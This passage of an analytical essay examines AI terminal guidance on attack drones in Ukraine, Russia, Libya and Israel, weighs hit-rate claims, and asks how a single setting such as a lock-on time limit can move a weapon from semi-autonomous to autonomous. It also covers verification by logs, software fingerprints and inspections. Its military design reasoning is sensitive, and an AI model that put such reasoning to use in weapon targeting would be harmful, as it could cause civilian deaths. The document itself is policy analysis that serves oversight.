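5. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections, for example towards the thinnest armour on a tank. If jamming has cut the link, the drone completes its dive alone.

At 100 km/h, a drone covers the last 250 metres in nine seconds. Other systems take over earlier. TFL-1, described in Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, guides the drone for the last 400 to 500 metres, which would take up to 18 seconds. A kit from the company ZIR System can operate by itself for up to 3 kilometres, or nearly two minutes at that speed. If the link is down, nobody can call the drone off during that time, even if a bus pulls up beside the target.

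An intercepted video of one attack fits this sequence. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*, the display shows the signal dropping several times and, at 56 seconds, a message that the drone is awaiting confirmation of its target. The drone locks on about six seconds later. If the pilot gave that confirmation, as the message suggests, the drone was semi-autonomous by the American definition.

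A pilot's confirmation may mean little if the pilot can't make out the target. CSIS reports that recognition software on Ukrainian drones finds targets at an average range of 1 kilometre in combat, while many drones still send poor analogue video. If the camera's view is 500 metres wide at that distance and the picture is 640 pixels across, a seven-metre lorry is about nine pixels long. Under the directive, the pilot who presses the button has selected the target, but the pilot has little except the software's label to judge it by.

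### What guidance does to hit rates

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drone attacks that hit their target from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, so that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. These figures are at least consistent. An army needs an average of about eight drones per hit at a hit rate of 12 per cent, and about 1.3 at 75 per cent.

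But the figures come from interviews, some with companies that sell the technology, not from a controlled trial. The size of the gain also depends on the pilot. CSIS puts the hit rate of highly skilled pilots without guidance at 30 to 50 per cent, so a rise to 70 or 80 per cent would multiply their hit rate by between 1.4 and 2.7.

The figure of 80 per cent was still a forecast in July 2024, when a Ukrainian official told Reuters that drones with AI could reach about that rate, according to the Christian Science Monitor. By March 2025 developers claimed to have reached it, while frontline commanders reported mixed results, according to Euromaidan Press (2025), summarising an article in *Forbes*. Accounts also differ on moving targets. Manufacturers said their systems hit vehicles travelling at 64 or even 80 km/h, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*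 stated that the drones could not yet hit moving trucks.

Developers and commanders may calculate hit rates differently. If 100 drones take off, 40 crash or lose their way before the pilot can lock on to anything, and 48 of the other 60 hit, the developer can correctly report a hit rate of 80 per cent and the commander one of 48 per cent. In a fair trial, the same pilots would fly drones with the guidance switched on or off at random, against the same jamming, and the hit rate would include every drone that took off.

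A hit also doesn't mean that the drone destroyed its target, or that the target was the right one. CSIS notes that the guidance will probably bring a drone down on a tank, but not necessarily on its weak point. Guidance also helps a drone hit a vehicle that the pilot marked by mistake. If pilots mark the wrong vehicle in 10 out of 100 attacks, a hit rate of 15 per cent would produce one or two wrong hits, and a rate of 75 per cent would produce seven or eight. The army could avoid this increase by flying only a fifth as many drones, which would be enough for the same number of hits.

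### Small changes that cross the line

Suppose a drone has locked on to a moving rocket launcher and lost its link, and then smoke hides the launcher. If the smoke clears after three seconds, a launcher driving at 60 km/h can have moved only 50 metres, and a vehicle of the same shape within that distance is almost certainly the same one. After 30 seconds the launcher could be anywhere within 500 metres, an area 100 times as large, which might also contain a similar-looking lorry loaded with pipes. After five minutes the launcher could be 5 kilometres away.

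If a drone loses the particular vehicle its pilot marked and is still searching five minutes later, it is in effect looking for any vehicle of that type. A programmer could cause this by changing one number, the time limit for regaining a lost target, from 3 seconds to 300.

| What the drone does after losing its link | Who selected the vehicle it hits | Kind of weapon under the US directive |
|---|---|---|
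| Follows the marked launcher without a break | The operator | Semi-autonomous |
| Loses the launcher for 3 seconds and finds it within 50 metres | Almost certainly the operator | Semi-autonomous |
| Loses the launcher for 30 seconds and attacks one like it within 500 metres | Unclear | Open to argument |
| Attacks another launcher in a column that the operator selected as a group | The operator | Semi-autonomous |
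| Attacks the most similar vehicle in view when the launcher disappears | The software | Autonomous |
| Searches a map square for any launcher | The software | Autonomous |

The directive sets no time limit for regaining a target, and the 2023 version dropped the earlier design rule against selecting new targets after losing contact with the operator.

The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the military intends, so a fault does not change a weapon's class. If a weapon tracking a launcher hits a bus that crosses in front of the launcher, an investigator could not tell from the burnt-out bus whether the tracking software had slipped or engineers had set it to take the most similar vehicle in view. The weapon is semi-autonomous and has malfunctioned in the first case, but is autonomous in the second.

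Some Ukrainian companies are working towards the kinds of attack in the last rows of the table. ZIR's drone kit can recognise infantry, tanks, trucks and civilian cars. According to CSIS, it can lock on to a target a kilometre away, and it can also be programmed before take-off to find and attack targets in a set zone without any communication. CSIS gives much weaker evidence for the second use. It mentions a successful three-mile flight without satellite navigation, but no test in which the drone found and attacked a target by itself.

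The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module for $50 to $100 and has described five stages toward full autonomy. When CSIS wrote, the module in use was at the first stage, in which a pilot marks the target. A later stage adds neural networks that identify targets automatically. The company hopes that a pilot will eventually need only to launch the drone and mark a point on a map. The drone could still be semi-autonomous if that point is a particular bunker, but it would be autonomous if the point only marks where the drone starts looking for a target.

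### Radar hunters and automatic defences

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is one of the easier weapons to classify because it never depended on a link. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case on the laws of war, reprints an article from The Verge that explains how the weapon works. A crew launches the Harpy from the ground into an area where it can circle for up to nine hours. It searches for the signals of air-defence radars and dives on any it finds. The long flight time is important because radar crews often switch off their equipment to hide it. The Harpy's maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, calls it an autonomous weapon. That label is also correct under the US directive, because the crew picks an area and a type of target rather than a particular radar.

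The same company's Harop is harder to label because crews can use it in more than one way. It carries a camera and a data link, so an operator can watch the target and approve or abandon the dive, which makes the attack semi-autonomous. According to some descriptions, it can also home in on radars by itself, which would make the attack autonomous unless someone had first selected the particular radar.

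Weapons that defend ships and bases have had automatic modes for decades. Aegis and Patriot have one mode in which the crew must approve each shot and another in which the system can fire at incoming threats unless the crew stops it. The crew moves the system from semi-autonomous to autonomous on purpose, with a control that everyone in the room knows about, and can switch it back when the attack ends. Patriot's accidents in 2003 show how badly a crew can use such a system, but people already knew it could fire automatically.

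If a gun in one of these defences keeps firing after its network link fails, nobody is supervising it, and the reason for exempting it from senior review no longer applies. Designers could make the gun hold fire whenever it loses contact, but an enemy could then stop it from firing by jamming the link just before an attack.

### Drones in Ukraine and Russia

In 2024 Ukraine bought about 10,000 drones with AI guidance, half a per cent of the nearly 2 million it contracted that year. Kateryna Bondar, who studied the programme, estimated that the armed forces wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones they bought in 2025, or about a million (Breaking Defense, 2025). The defence site Trench Art reports that AI targeting came into large-scale use on short-range drones in 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

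There is good evidence that these drones can follow a marked target, but much less that they select targets themselves. CSIS found that attacks still generally required human approval and that fully autonomous systems were not yet on the battlefield. But that was the situation around the end of 2024, and the technology has changed a great deal since then.

The most important recent case is the Hornet, a loitering munition with a range of more than 200 kilometres. A defence source told Janes (2026) in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of them in three months against targets inside Russia, mostly with AI guidance and targeting. Janes' reference book describes the Hornet's system as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously. If operators let it do all three on its own, these would be thousands of autonomous attacks. But "AI targeting" could also mean that the software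 finds a lorry and an operator confirms it as a target.

A statement by Ukraine's defence ministry about its long-range drones is ambiguous in the same way. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) reports that operators fly the drones to a designated map grid, where onboard systems take over "navigation and targeting." If planners have already chosen a target in that grid, such as an oil refinery, the software only guides the drone to it. But if the software searches the grid for any military vehicle, the drone is autonomous.

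The evidence about Russian weapons is also uncertain. Just Security reports that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence called an autonomous loitering munition. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, which would make it an autonomous weapon. But this description comes from Ukraine, which may have examined the drone closely but, being at war with Russia, also has reasons to make it sound alarming.

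Such claims are hard to judge from video, as an earlier Russian drone, the Lancet-3, shows. Its maker advertised that it could identify and attack targets automatically, a claim Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS called unverified. Videos of its operators' screens often showed a box that moved with the target and the words "target locked." An independent analysis then suggested that Russia had turned this feature off. Breaking Defense points out that even while the feature was on, viewers could not tell from the videos whether the software was guiding the drone or only highlighting the target for a person.

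Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a report that ten drones killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. After someone switched them to "Terminator mode", the drones reportedly cut their links, searched for targets and attacked without further human input. The report relies on Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer. Ukraine's government has not confirmed it, and its official position is that it has no drones that select and attack targets by themselves.

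If the account is true, a setting made the drones autonomous weapons for one mission. The official denial is hard to assess because, according to CSIS, Ukrainian law and policy did not define an autonomous weapon. Small Wars Journal also writes that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception. That is hard to reconcile with the large quantities of terminal guidance Ukraine has bought, unless the ban is narrower than it appears.

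### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Many news reports have described the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes, as the first machine to hunt down people by itself. They relied on a March 2021 report by a UN panel of experts on Libya, which describes how the Tripoli government's forces pursued retreating fighters in 2020. Rešlová reprints the relevant paragraphs.

The panel wrote that convoys and retreating fighters had been attacked by combat drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems", a label it applied to the Kargu-2, and by other loitering munitions. It said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

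These sentences do not establish that a Kargu-2 selected and killed anyone. They list several kinds of weapon without specifying which one hit which target, and they describe how the munitions were programmed, not what happened in any particular attack. The offensive also used howitzers and rockets, so it is even harder to attribute a death to one drone. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) also notes that the panel did not state for certain that such systems had killed people.

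The word "find" suggests that the panel thought the drones could search for targets themselves, which would make them autonomous under the US directive. The ability to attack without a link would not be enough to make them autonomous, since a VGI-9 drone can do that too. But the paragraphs contain no evidence, such as recovered software or an operator's account, that anybody used the Kargu-2 to search for targets by itself.

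The manufacturer's statements don't settle the question. STM advertised learning software that could respond to vehicles and people. After the UN report, it denied that its drone had attacked autonomously in Libya, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. A company has a reason to exaggerate a drone's abilities in advertising and to understate them when lawyers and journalists ask about a killing.

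### Is the distinction still workable?

Commenting on Libya, Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge that "the Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." If the same is true of most drones, the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons may be unworkable, because a change of setting or a software update can move a weapon across it without anyone outside the unit noticing.

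Software can also change faster than the procedures meant to control it. Small Wars Journal argues that military institutions expect to define the rules for a piece of equipment, buy it and then maintain it, but that a software update a week after delivery can greatly expand what a drone does. Ukraine's Zvook network, for example, uses microphones to detect aircraft by sound. According to CSIS, its engineers need about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone, and then they update all the stations remotely. An engineer could send a new targeting mode to thousands of attack drones in much the same way.

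Jamming adds pressure to let drones search for longer on their own. A drone that aborts its attack when it loses its target wastes the flight, so its unit will ask for more time to find the target again. Because each extension looks like a fix for a specific problem, engineers might raise the limit from 3 seconds to 10 because of smoke, to 30 because of trees, and to 300 because launchers hide in barns, and end up with an autonomous weapon that no one decided to build.

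The alternative is to classify each mode of use and each order as semi-autonomous or autonomous, instead of classifying the drone as a whole. The laws of war mostly work like this already. A soldier may lawfully shoot an attacker but not a prisoner, even with the same rifle. Under this approach, an army would classify the lock-on mode as semi-autonomous and the search mode as autonomous, and a commander would need separate authority to use the search mode. The directive comes close to this when it forbids commanders to use a semi-autonomous weapon for autonomous attacks without approval.

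This is the better of the two conclusions for an armed force that wants to follow its own rules, because commanders can know which mode they ordered even if outsiders can't. But commanders would need more exact rules than the directive provides. A rule might let a drone regain a lost target only if no similar vehicle was close enough to be mistaken for it, and otherwise require the drone to break off. The people who approved the mode would have to review any update that lengthened the time limit or added a type of target.

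The argument from rifles is weaker between enemies. A government cannot discipline another country's drone units, and it may fear that they will switch on the search mode as soon as a war goes badly. The broader reading of the UN's working definition would address this by counting as autonomous any weapon that is *able* to select targets. But that reading would cover a large share of the drones with recognition software, including those whose pilots mark every target, and armies that depend on these drones would have a strong reason to reject it.

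### What logs, inspections and technical limits could verify

Investigators can reconstruct what an air-defence crew did because the equipment usually survives. After the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, they could compare the crew's reports with the data Aegis had recorded. But an attack drone normally destroys its memory when it explodes.

The control station survives, and it could save the image the operator marked, the time, the mode and the software version. These records would show whether a person selected a target, but not what the drone hit after the link failed. If the drone lost track of the launcher five seconds later and found another vehicle 200 metres away, the record of that would be destroyed with it. Small Wars Journal warns that autonomous attacks may leave few operator logs or video feeds for this reason, which would make violations easier to deny.

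Armies can fill part of the gap. A second drone outside the jamming could film the impact, and investigators could compare its video with the picture the operator marked. A reusable drone would help even more, because it could bring back a complete log of its flight, including every break in its tracking. The Fourth Law was testing one that drops a bomb under automatic guidance and then flies home under its pilot's control.

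An army could check for unauthorised updates with a digital fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from a file's contents and changes if anyone alters them. Before each launch, the control station would compare the fingerprint of the drone's software with that of the approved version. The fingerprint must also cover the settings, because someone could change a setting from 3 seconds to 300 without altering the main program. A match shows that the drone has the approved software, but not that the officials who approved it understood everything it could do.

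Foreign inspectors would have a harder task. Ukrainian firms encrypt their software so that Russia cannot copy it from captured drones, and this would keep inspectors out too. Governments would also hesitate to reveal which shapes their drones recognise, since an enemy could use this to design decoys.

Inspectors might learn something about how a drone behaves without reading its software. On a test range, an operator could mark a lorry as the target, and the inspectors could then cut the link, hide the lorry behind a screen and leave an identical one in view. The drone would fail if it attacked the second lorry and pass if it broke off, but a pass would apply only to the software and settings it had that day.

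Technical limits could make crossing the line slower or harder. The VGI-9 has a PIN code to stop an enemy from using a captured drone. A similar code, held by a senior officer, could restrict access to a search mode. The drone's software could also prevent the warhead from arming until an operator has marked a target, or disarm it if the drone loses the target for too long. These locks work best against carelessness and unauthorised use by a single crew, but a government that owned the software could remove them.

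A stronger limit is to leave out software that recognises types of target. Simple tracking software follows a patch of the picture from frame to frame and has no category for "launcher", so it cannot search a valley for one. An inspector could also confirm that recognition software is absent more easily than check for a hidden setting, at least if the drone's computer were too weak to run it. But simple trackers lose their targets more often when smoke or trees get in the way, and they are more likely to switch to a passing bus. Recognition software could prevent some of those mistakes, but it would also give the drone most of what it needs to choose a target by itself.
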